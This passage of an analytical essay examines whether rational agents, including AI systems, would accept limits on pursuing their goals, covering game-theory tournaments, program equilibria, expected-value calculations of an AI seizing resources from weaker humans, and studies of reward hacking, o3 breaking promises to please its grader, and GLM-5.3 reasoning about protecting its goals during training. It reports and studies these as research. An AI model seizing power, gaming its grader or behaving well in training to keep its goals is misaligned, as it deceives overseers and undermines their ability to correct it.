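A rational agent could keep its final goals forever and still accept limits on how it pursues them. Gauthier's argument that it should do so assumes two things about its situation that instrumental rationality does not guarantee. First, other agents must be able to tell how it is disposed to act, since his condition on *p*/*q* fails if exploiters can easily pass as cooperators. Second, the agent must gain more by dealing with the others than by overpowering them.

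### Danielson's tournaments

In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) tested whether constraint benefits agents that can recognise each other. He had computer programs play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and each program knew the other's strategy before it moved. He made sure the programs could not expect to gain anything from each other later, because even a selfish player may cooperate to avoid retaliation when the same players meet repeatedly. *Rational Choice for Machines* (1997), a review of the book, quotes his remark that if one-shot games did not exist, "moral theorists would need to invent them".

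Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, describes the main types of agent. Conditional cooperators, modelled on Gauthier's constrained maximisers, cooperate with anyone who will cooperate with them. Danielson saw that these agents give something up for nothing when they cooperate with a program that always cooperates. He introduced the reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only with agents that would otherwise defect, and exploits the rest.

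The table applies these strategies to the earlier exchange of fuel and a lamp, where mutual cooperation is worth 2/3 to each side and mutual defection 1/3. Each row gives one type's payoffs against all four types, assuming they always recognise each other.

| Type | Always cooperates | Always defects | Conditional | Reciprocal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
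| Always defects | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Conditional | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 7/12 |
| Reciprocal | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Both kinds of selective cooperator do better than the defector, which supports Danielson's main claim that moral programs can outdo amoral ones. But the reciprocal cooperator, which Gauthier called a moral monster, does best. Its whole advantage over the conditional cooperator comes from exploiting the agents that always cooperate.

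Danielson replied that sparing unconditional cooperators also helps defectors, who live off them. Suppose a population contains only conditional and unconditional cooperators. Everyone gets 2/3, so nothing stops the unconditional cooperators from becoming more common. Once they make up more than half the population, a new defector will do better than anyone else. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this by driving the unconditional cooperators out. Gauthier compared this policy to a farmer's killing all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes.

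Philipps thinks the attempt to derive morality from rationality fails at this point, because nobody would accept such a policy towards real people. The defence is also wrong about the reciprocal cooperator's motive. This agent exploits the innocent for its own immediate gain, and would do so even if there were no defectors to starve.

The reciprocal strategy also has a practical problem. When two reciprocal cooperators meet, neither can safely commit to cooperating first, because the other would exploit the commitment. The 2/3 in the table depends on an extra rule that agents of the same type cooperate. Danielson had proposed a restricted version of this rule.

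An agent that others can read may benefit from being visibly stubborn as well as from being visibly fair. In the game of Chicken, for example, the worst result for each player comes when both defect. Philipps describes two farmers whose fields lie behind the same dike before a storm. Either can save both farms by reinforcing the dike alone, but each would rather leave the work to the other. A farmer who sees that his neighbour will never help does best to do all the work himself. The successful type in this game is therefore a bully, who yields to tough opponents but not to soft ones.

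### Programs that read programs

Computer scientists study a more exact version of Danielson's idea, in which each player submits a program that takes the other player's code as input and chooses an act. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, define a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player could do better by changing only their own.

The simplest example in the prisoner's dilemma is a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate and get 2/3 each. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1/3. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, although it never is when players choose acts directly. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so the ability to read code makes cooperation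 possible but doesn't ensure it.

CliqueBot would defect against a program that behaved identically but had one variable with a different name. The programs that *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls FairBots avoid this by reasoning about behaviour. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a FairBot that searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it doesn't find one.

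Two copies of this program cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is high enough, even though each copy's choice depends on the other's. If there were a short enough proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so the statement that both cooperate would be true. A result in logic called Löb's theorem says that if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then the system can prove the statement. Andrew Critch and colleagues used a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length to show that the copies cooperate.

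Proofs of this kind are hard to obtain for programs written by a rival. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs of any kind received each other's code. Attempts to analyse the code went so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played at random.

Duclaux and colleagues also study partial transparency, where a program receives only a probability estimate of which program it faces. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the amount that emerged when more successful programs spread. This fits Gauthier's expectation that constraint benefits agents more as they get better at recognizing each other's dispositions.

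### Experiments with language models

Language models can now do some of the reading that the programs of 2013 could not. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave several models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84% with every other name in the code scrambled as well. That is good recognition by Gauthier's standard, although people wrote these strategies for a library, not to deceive a reader.

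The researchers then had models write programs to play against each other and revise them over ten stages. They told some models only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The pure payoff maximisers and the deceptive models exploited the cooperative models only moderately. When the researchers simulated competition among the types in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could become stable. In a coin-collecting game on a grid, the pure payoff maximisers took over.

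This is weak evidence for Gauthier's argument, because repetition gives selfish agents another reason to cooperate. The programs also relied less on reading code after the first stage, and the models increasingly responded to how the opponent had played.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models in dilemmas that the players faced only once, and the models defected throughout. The researchers then tried adding repetition, reputation, contracts and mediators, of which the last two worked best. A contract makes players pay each other depending on how they act, which changes the payoffs much as Hobbes's ruler does.

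A mediator works more like Gauthier's constraint. It is a third party that publishes its plan and lets players delegate their decisions to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. A player who delegates then never does worse than by defecting, and gets 2/3 if the other delegates too. The models mostly gave self-interested reasons for their choices. They could therefore accept constraint without caring about each other, but only when someone supplied a reliable way for the other players to see it.

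Glass tested written strategies instead of code. In each round, one player, the dictator, can read another player's strategy before either splitting a prize equally with that player or keeping all of it. Language models judged what each of nine strategies would do against every other. The winner, Mirror, shares with any strategy that would share with it. The strategy that always shares and the one that always takes finished in the last two places.

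A strategy close to Danielson's reciprocal cooperator came second. It takes from those that always share, and from others that are generous to exploiters. It lost to Mirror by only 0.05 points out of about 59, because of a strategy called Chivalry, which treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. When Glass simulated strong competition among the strategies, about 80% of starting populations ended with the unconditional sharers practically extinct. They survived in the other 20%, where Chivalry was usually common at the start. Whether exploiting unconditional sharers is the best policy therefore depends on how many others will punish it.

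In all of these games, the strategy an agent shows is the one it acts on. Real agents may show one program and run another. Even an honest agent may be hard to read if its dispositions depend on millions of learned connections. An agent reading another needs some assurance that it has seen the program the other runs and understood it.

### Cooperating because the other reasons alike

An agent may not need to inspect its counterpart if it knows that both reason the same way. Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Scientific American* in 1983 that perfectly rational players in identical positions will reach the same decision. They can therefore ignore the cases where only one defects, and choose mutual cooperation over mutual defection. He called this superrationality. When he put a version of the prisoner's dilemma to twenty acquaintances by letter, fourteen defected.

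In *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher made a related argument that an agent can treat its choice as a means to its counterpart's similar choice, even though one does not cause the other. If two copies of the sand counter face the fuel dilemma, both will choose the same act, so each gets 2/3 by cooperating and 1/3 by defecting.

Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because defecting still gives a better result whatever the other copy has decided. Even if the reasoning is sound, it applies only where the two decisions are closely connected. A human and a sand counter may reason so differently that neither learns much about the other's choice from its own. Two copies of the same program also face different decisions if only one of them is armed, so the armed copy can choose to attack without implying that the other will.

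### Creatures too weak to resist

Hobbes assumed that people are roughly equal in power, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. Nobody can be safe by strength alone, so everyone has a reason to seek peace.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined a case without this equality, in which rational creatures lived among us but were too weak in body and mind to resist us or ever make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own no property. He added that Europeans, tempted by their superiority over the native peoples of America, had imagined that the same relation held there and had abandoned humanity as well as justice.

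Gauthier accepted a similar limit, since his bargain covers only those with something to offer. He wrote that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

Few parties are completely helpless, so it is useful to ask how much power makes a difference. Suppose trade would give the stronger of two sides 6 out of 10 units of fuel. It could instead try to seize all 10. Let *p* be its chance of success, and let *c* be what the attempt would cost, whether or not it succeeded. The expected value of seizure is then

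10p − c

If the sides are evenly matched, with *p* at 0.5 and *c* at 2, seizure is worth 3 and trade is better. If the stronger side is almost certain to win and would lose little by fighting, with *p* at 0.95 and *c* at 1, seizure is worth 8.5. An agent with the same goal and skill at choosing means therefore trades in the first case and attacks in the second.

The weaker side could offer more. A deal that left it with 1 unit would give the stronger side 9, more than the 8.5 it expects from fighting. Fighting wastes resources, so there is often a bargain that both prefer. But the weaker side can keep at most 1.5 units this way, and if it needs 2 to survive, no deal that lets it survive will prevent the attack. As *p* approaches 1 and *c* approaches 0, the amount it can keep shrinks to zero.

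Reading the stronger side's intentions does not solve this problem. In the case where seizure is worth 8.5, the weaker side might know that the stronger side intends to seize and still have no way to make seizure less attractive.

### Reasons for the strong to hold back

Glass introduces his game with two species that meet in space, one of them far more advanced. The dictator in any round has all the power, yet strategies that share selectively do best, because every strategy plays both roles. A player that takes when it is strong risks losing its share when it is weak. If one side were always the dictator, taking would be better every time, so the game doesn't show that a permanently stronger side has reason to share.

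A powerful agent might still fear meeting a stronger one that would judge it by how it had treated the weak. Whether this fear should restrain it depends on its goals. Glass sets the prize at 60 units and assumes that each additional unit matters less to a player than the last. Sharing then lowers the dictator's utility by about 0.68, and receiving a share raises the recipient's by about 3.43. If the agent expects one encounter with a weaker agent and one with a stronger, sharing raises its expected utility if it increases the chance of receiving a share later by more than about 20 percentage points.

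The sand counter values every unit equally. If it shares, it gives up 30 units now and could gain at most 30 later, so it would break even only if sharing turned certain loss into certain gain. Fear of a stronger judge therefore gives only some agents a good reason for restraint.

An agent that is still weak but expects to become strong has a better reason to bind itself. Suppose people can switch off a machine today but will not be able to next year, when seizing the fuel would be worth 8.5 units to it and trade only 6. If they can see that it is disposed to attack, they will switch it off now and it will get nothing. The machine would do better to bind itself never to attack, even though it will then get 2.5 units less next year than it could by attacking. This is Gauthier's argument at its most persuasive, and it needs both of his conditions. People must still have enough power to withhold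 what the machine needs, and they must be able to tell a lasting commitment from a temporary pretence.

### Is ethics an attractor?

Some writers expect intelligence itself to lead agents to cooperate. Benson-Tilsen and Soares quote Mark Waser's 2008 claim that "ethics is actually an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior". An attractor is a state towards which a system tends from many starting points. Waser argues that cooperation and trade help with many goals, just as self-preservation and resources do. J. Storrs Hall similarly expected powerful AI systems to behave ethically so that they could benefit from trade and comparative advantage.

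Comparative advantage means that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Suppose a machine can make 10 lamps or 10 cans of fuel a day, while a person can make 1 lamp or 2 cans. The machine gives up one can for every lamp it makes, while the person gives up two. If the person spends two days making 4 cans and trades them for 3 of the machine's lamps, the person has one more lamp than they could have made in that time. The machine gets 4 cans, one more than it could have made in the time it spent on the 3 lamps.

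This shows that trading is better for the machine than leaving the person alone, but not that it is better than taking the person's workshop. If the machine could use the workshop to make another 10 cans a day, the trading profit of one can every two days would be a poor reason to leave the workshop with the person.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach the same conclusion in their model of resources, where agents trade and cooperate only as long as this brings them more than force or other means would. Waser's claim is therefore plausible for agents that need each other and cannot easily win a fight. It may also hold for a powerful agent that depends on skills or knowledge it would destroy by attacking. If only half of the 10 units survived a successful attack, attacking with a 0.95 chance of success at a cost of 1 would be worth 3.75, less than the 6 from trade. But the greater intelligence that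 helps an agent see the benefits of cooperation also tends to raise *p*, lower *c* and make human help easier to replace, which can remove those benefits.

Also, Waser's argument can establish only part of ethics, since two traders who cooperate perfectly may still rob a third party that can do nothing for either of them.

### Conflicting goals and destructive conflict

In an exchange in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Rory Svarc argued that conflict between AI systems and people need not end in destruction, since nation-states often have conflicting goals and do not inevitably destroy each other. He also argued that AI systems might want some power without wanting it enough to eliminate humanity.

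Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they were sympathetic to both points and had never claimed destruction was certain. But peace between states relies on each fearing the damage the other could do. This deterrence requires roughly comparable powers, and people might be unable to deter a vastly more powerful system. In the terms of the seizure example, the comparison with states assumes a moderate *p* and a high *c*. They added that over the thousands of years they were considering, even states may cause an extinction-level catastrophe.

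States may also hold back because they care somewhat about people abroad. Such concern could protect a weak party when deterrence fails. If the stronger side in the seizure example valued the weaker side's survival at more than 2.5 units, it would prefer trade, worth 6, to a destructive seizure otherwise worth 8.5. But this concern is part of an agent's final goals, and nothing in the example requires a rational agent to have it.

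How people treat AI systems also affects the calculation. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that catastrophe would be more likely if people constantly replaced these systems, took the products of their labour and frustrated most of their goals. Suppose such treatment left a system with 1 unit instead of 6. Seizure would then be the better choice even with a 50% chance of success, which makes it worth 3. People can therefore reduce the danger by offering acceptable terms while power is roughly balanced. Such offers help less once seizure is worth 8.5, because even an offer of 8 would be too low.

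Cappelen and colleagues also consider a future with many superintelligent systems, some of which share human goals. If the systems bargained, those on the human side could secure resources for people with little power of their own, much as Hobbes's weaker men protect themselves by joining forces. But the systems might fight instead, and hostile ones might find it easy to destroy humanity even if friendly ones existed. Making a system share human goals might also leave it less capable than its rivals, which would weaken its position in any bargain.

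## Whether real AI systems resemble ideal agents with random goals

Most of the theorems and calculations about arbitrary agents assume that an agent maximises expected utility and that its goals are like a random draw. Developers instead produce AI systems by training a neural network to predict human text, then adjusting it repeatedly so that it scores better on tasks. How far the results apply to such a system depends on how closely training makes it resemble the ideal agent.

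### The threat of exploitation

An agent that prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot will pay a penny for each swap and end up with its original apple, having lost three pence. Some writers, building on Omohundro, have used cases like this to argue that advanced AI will act as if it maximised expected utility, because otherwise others could exploit it. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divides the argument into three premises and rejects all of them.

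The argument relies on a theorem that any agent whose preferences meet four conditions behaves as if it had probabilities and utilities and maximised expected utility.

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, and keep B when C is likely enough.
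- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.

One premise is that an agent violating any of these conditions would accept a series of trades that leaves it certain to lose. The fruit trader illustrates this for transitivity, but nobody has shown it for continuity. Suppose an agent would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of disaster, and would pay the same to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk or any smaller one. It violates continuity, but each penny buys a reduction in risk, so the agent is not certain to lose. Bales thinks a system that regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad might behave like this. A swindler who promised it infinite value for £100 would not necessarily succeed, because the system would check whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere. Theorists can drop continuity and use a weaker model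 of the agent, but that model may yield fewer predictions.

Another premise is that developers will work so hard to make advanced AI competent that nobody will be able to exploit it. Bales points out that company boards face ruthless competition and still vote by majority, which can give a board circular preferences even when no member has them. Protection against exploitation through circular preferences matters little unless somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to take advantage of them and controls the goods to trade. A fraudster can also exploit an agent with perfectly consistent preferences by lying to it.

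Becoming consistent also takes work that could have gone into something more useful, such as a better understanding of financial markets. Exact maximisation takes an impossible amount of computation when an agent distinguishes very many states of the world. Even an AI system that designs its own successor might leave circular preferences in place. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor that prefers A to C will pay to replace C with A, which the designer considers a change for the worse.

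Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation would push AI systems towards maximizing expected utility, but not all the way. The push should be strongest in situations that a system often faces and in those where others are likely to exploit it.

The remaining premise is that knowing a system maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do. This knowledge helps only if we also know something about what the system values, because on its own it rules out no behaviour. We can describe even the fruit trader as a maximiser who values a banana most at noon, a carrot most at one o'clock and an apple most at two.

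These objections have limited force against the case for instrumental convergence, which requires only that agents be fairly good at choosing means. A sand counter with circular preferences about fruit would still have a use for the digger. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also covers many agents that do not choose optimally. But if predicting a system's behavior depends on knowing what it values, it matters a great deal whether random goals adequately represent the goals that training produces.

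### Caution about risk

An agent can also choose means sensibly without maximising an average. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, imagines a rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person, while at the other it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma expects many people to choose the certain rescue, and she finds this neither irrational nor immoral. They can choose it without thinking that the third life matters less than the first. A requirement to maximise the average is harder to believe because it would favour the gamble even if the chance of success were only 34%.

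Some decision theorists, including Lara Buchak, have developed theories that allow this kind of caution. On Buchak's approach, a gamble with two possible outcomes is worth

worst outcome + weight × (best outcome − worst outcome)

A cautious agent gives the better outcome a weight smaller than its probability. If the weight is the probability squared, the rescue gamble is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 lives, less than the one life saved for certain. A sand counter with this attitude would value the draw for the digger at 0.36 × 10 = 3.6 hours and book the guaranteed five hours instead.

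Caution does not always change the choice. If seizing ten units of fuel uses one unit and has a 0.95 chance of success, the same cautious agent values the attempt at −1 + 0.9025 × 10, or about 8, and still prefers it to a trade worth 6. Only a much more cautious agent, such as one that considers only the worst outcome, would trade. Such an agent might also see a rival as a danger worth removing, so caution does not reliably favour peace.

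Thoma gives a reason to expect AI systems to be neutral about risk anyway. A human rescue coordinator may face a choice like this once in a career, but a designer makes it for every system at once. Over a hundred independent cases, always taking the gamble saves 150 people on average and has a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than the safe policy. Or suppose a self-driving car has a 0.3% chance of killing one person if it stays in its lane and a 0.1% chance of killing two if it changes lanes. A driver might reasonably stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200.

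Whether the car should be cautious therefore depends on whether it acts for its driver or for the people who decide how all such cars behave. Instrumental rationality alone does not require agents to be neutral about risk, so if AI systems turn out to be neutral, this may be because developers judge them by their average results.

### Goals that training selects

Gallow's and Tarsney's models use random goals to represent an observer's ignorance of an agent's goals, but people who study a real system usually know something about its training, which makes some goals much more likely than others.

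The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*) thinks AI systems' lack of an evolutionary history removes most of the reason to fear them. Living things need a steady supply of resources to survive, so natural selection gave them signals such as pain and bitter tastes, which steer them away from danger before it kills them. Competition over resources also gave many animals a drive to dominate others. People instead select AI systems for usefulness, so Heylighen expects these systems to flatter their users, not compete with them.

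This is a good reason not to expect AI systems to value power for its own sake. But it does not refute Omohundro's argument, in which a chess robot avoids shutdown only so that it can keep playing.

Heylighen replies that this kind of reasoning would require too much computation. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game can go about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, more than any computer could examine. The real world offers far more possibilities. A system that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to plan for termites, rust, sunspots and so on without end. An intelligent system therefore has to ignore almost everything and consider only what looks relevant. Heylighen argues that language models learn what is relevant from human writing and absorb human values along with it, so a model asked for a plan to make as many paperclips as possible would consider machinery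 and materials but would never suggest using human flesh.

The argument rules out perfect planning, but agents can still plan well without it. Chess programs beat every human player while examining a tiny fraction of the possible games. A company can build up cash reserves without listing every misfortune they might cover, and reserves are useful partly because nobody can make such a list. Limited foresight therefore gives an agent a reason to want resources, even though it also makes planning for them harder.

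The point about human writing is more convincing for models that have only learned to predict text. Developers then train most models further with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever scores well. Even if developers want to select for usefulness, they can select only for what they measure. Heylighen himself describes reward hacking, where a system raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the measurement.

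*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* gives an example of the difference. In its experiments, language models played four games with built-in flaws, such as a score that only roughly tracked the real aim. The models often learned to exploit these flaws during reinforcement learning, though nobody had told them to.

### Reasoning, selection or imitation

Suppose a language model requests ten times as much computing time as a programming task needs. It may have inferred that more time would help it succeed. Training may have strengthened a habit of making such requests because models that made them scored higher. Or the model may be imitating people or fictional machines that gather resources in its training text. Different experiments test these explanations.

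| Explanation | What researchers could change | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Means-end reasoning | The task, or the model's beliefs, so that extra computing time no longer helps | The model stops asking |
| Selection by training | Which behaviour gets high scores, with the texts kept the same | Asking becomes more common only where it raises scores |
| Imitation of human text | The texts, with the scoring kept the same | Asking becomes more or less common with the examples |

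Only means-end reasoning would make the model behave like the agents in the theorems, which drop a means once it stops being useful. A habit can continue even when it no longer serves any goal. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, since training can strengthen a tendency to plan and human text can teach a model how planners think.

A single observation rarely shows whether a model favours self-preservation because it imitates the text it was trained on or because training selected for it. Models that have only learned to predict text already tend to give answers that favour self-preservation, which suggests imitation. But further training on human ratings can make such answers more common, which suggests that selection also contributes.

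Selection is enough to explain the result in the four flawed games, because exploiting the flaws directly raised the score. To test for means-end reasoning, researchers could move the flaw after training and see whether the model repeats the old trick even though it no longer works, as it would if it had learned a habit, or looks for the new flaw, as it would if it reasoned about how to score well.

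### Experiments on seeking reward

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about the grader, the automatic process that scores their answers, and observed how their behaviour changed. A model that seeks a high score from the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore had to create a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developers intend.

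In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other's described the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a programming task. The researchers left the grader's preference out of the instructions because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

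The table gives the share of cases in which an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model each broke its promise. Both versions were saved during reinforcement learning that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

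The late version's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 programming evaluations, the models also generally became more likely to side with the grader during training. Their behaviour changed comparatively little over the same period when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

Selection by training explains why the difference grew better than imitation does. Both versions had learned from the same human text before reinforcement learning began, and the two sets of invented documents matched except for who preferred what. The experiment also gives some evidence of means-end reasoning. The late version of o3 mostly stopped breaking its promise when it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, just as the brother would stop wanting penicillin if his beliefs about it changed.

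That evidence is incomplete, because training might have produced a simple rule of doing whatever the grader favours. Højmark and colleagues also note that their measure does not distinguish models that want approval for its own sake from models that want it as a means, for example to avoid having their goals changed. Further documents could help distinguish them by leading a model to believe that the grader's approval no longer affected its training or anything else. A model that wanted approval only as a means would then lose its reason to seek it, while one that valued approval for its own sake would continue to seek it.

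Nobody has yet settled this question for o3. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one participant who had examined the model's reasoning recalls that many people thought it was simply seeking reward on its current task. The participant thinks the correct interpretation is "we can't tell what it is". Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several motives that training could favour, such as caring about the reward for a whole training task or about the credit that training assigns to each action. These motives can produce the same behaviour during training and different behaviour afterwards.

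*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the same effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show what made o3 more sensitive to its grader. But the result counts against any claim that reinforcement learning by itself makes models seek reward.

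Text can also change how models treat rewards. In preliminary experiments, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Anthropic's model Claude exploits flaws in scoring but gave no examples of it doing so (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). This training could make the behaviour more or less common. A model that cheats may therefore have learned to do so partly from what people write about AI. The o3 comparison is informative because it changes the amount of reinforcement learning while keeping the text about AI the same.

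### Why varied training may favour general strategies

Suppose developers train a model for 1,000 rounds. If they use the same task throughout, every round can strengthen both a trick that works only on that task and the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. If the trick is more common at the start, it may well end up dominant. If the developers instead divide the rounds evenly among 100 tasks that each need a different trick, each trick can gain strength in only 10 rounds, while the general strategy can still gain strength in all 1,000.

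*Physics of RL* studies this idea in a simplified mathematical model. The general strategy comes to dominate if training is varied enough, however rare the strategy is at the start. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot, so the variety needed grows roughly as a power of the strategy's initial rarity.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more general framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. It leads to a similar prediction that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers also tested the framework on real models.

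This mechanism resembles the instrumental convergence thesis, with training tasks in place of final goals. A behaviour that helps with many tasks is reinforced in all of them, so a system could acquire a habit of gathering information or resources without working out that they serve its goals. The goals do not have to be random, because the variety comes from the tasks developers choose. However, training can strengthen only behaviour that raises scores on the tasks it includes. If overpowering people never raised a score, selection would not favour it directly, even if it might be useful to a system that planned ahead.

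Researchers could test whether varied training produces planners or just systems with general habits by training copies of one model on different numbers of tasks, using the same total computation for each copy. They could then put the copies in a situation where gathering resources plainly lowers the score. A planner would stop gathering them, but a system with a strong habit might continue.

Very narrow training can also have general effects. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a language model to maximise its payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. It then behaved more selfishly elsewhere, including in an ordinary dictator game and a questionnaire about narcissism.

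The model may have kept the money in the dictator game because it had acquired a goal of maximising its payoff, or because training had strengthened a general habit of taking. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training another copy against an opponent that punishes defection, so that cooperating pays best. A copy that had acquired the goal would still keep the money in the dictator game, where nobody can punish it, while a copy that had acquired a habit of cooperating would share more.

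Neither explanation fits the questionnaire answers well, because calling oneself superior to others earns no payoff and is not the habit that training strengthened. The model may have taken on the character of a selfish person, since people in human writing who exploit a cooperative partner often have other unpleasant traits. Researchers could test this by first training the model on stories about ruthless players who are modest and generous outside the game.

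### A model that considers its own training

An AI system that wanted to keep its goals would have reason to consider how its conduct might lead developers to change them. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found reasoning of this kind in GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model. They came across it while reading records of ordinary tests that did not mention training or future models. The model occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its answers, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. In deciding what to do, it sometimes also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations.

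Højmark and Newman worry that a system with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals and pursue them later. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers intended.

The reasoning resembles the paperclip machine's reasoning about the pill, so it may be a real case of goal preservation. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it developed during reinforcement learning, out of elaborate reasoning about graders and rewards. Imitation is also a serious possibility, because people have written a lot about AI systems that behave well in training to protect their goals, and a model could repeat that reasoning without having a goal to protect.

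The model's written reasoning is not enough to decide between these. In tests of the two versions of o3, Højmark and colleagues found reasoning about graders in 30–32% of the records but actions aimed at graders in 39–42%. A model can also write down a consideration that doesn't affect what it does.

Invented documents could provide better evidence. They would lead one copy of GLM-5.3 to believe that developers will train later models on its answers, and another copy to believe that developers will discard its answers. If the model acts to protect its goals, the two copies should behave differently when a tempting action would set a bad example. If it only imitates what people write about training, both copies might produce the same reasoning and act alike.

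To find out where the reasoning came from, developers could check whether it became more common across versions saved throughout reinforcement learning. They could also train a copy without the texts that discuss AI systems protecting their goals. If the reasoning still appeared, and the copy's actions still depended on whether it expected its answers to shape later models, the case for means-end reasoning would be much stronger. This would then be evidence of goal preservation in a system whose goals are far from random, since GLM-5.3 seems to protect what it takes to be its developers' intentions.
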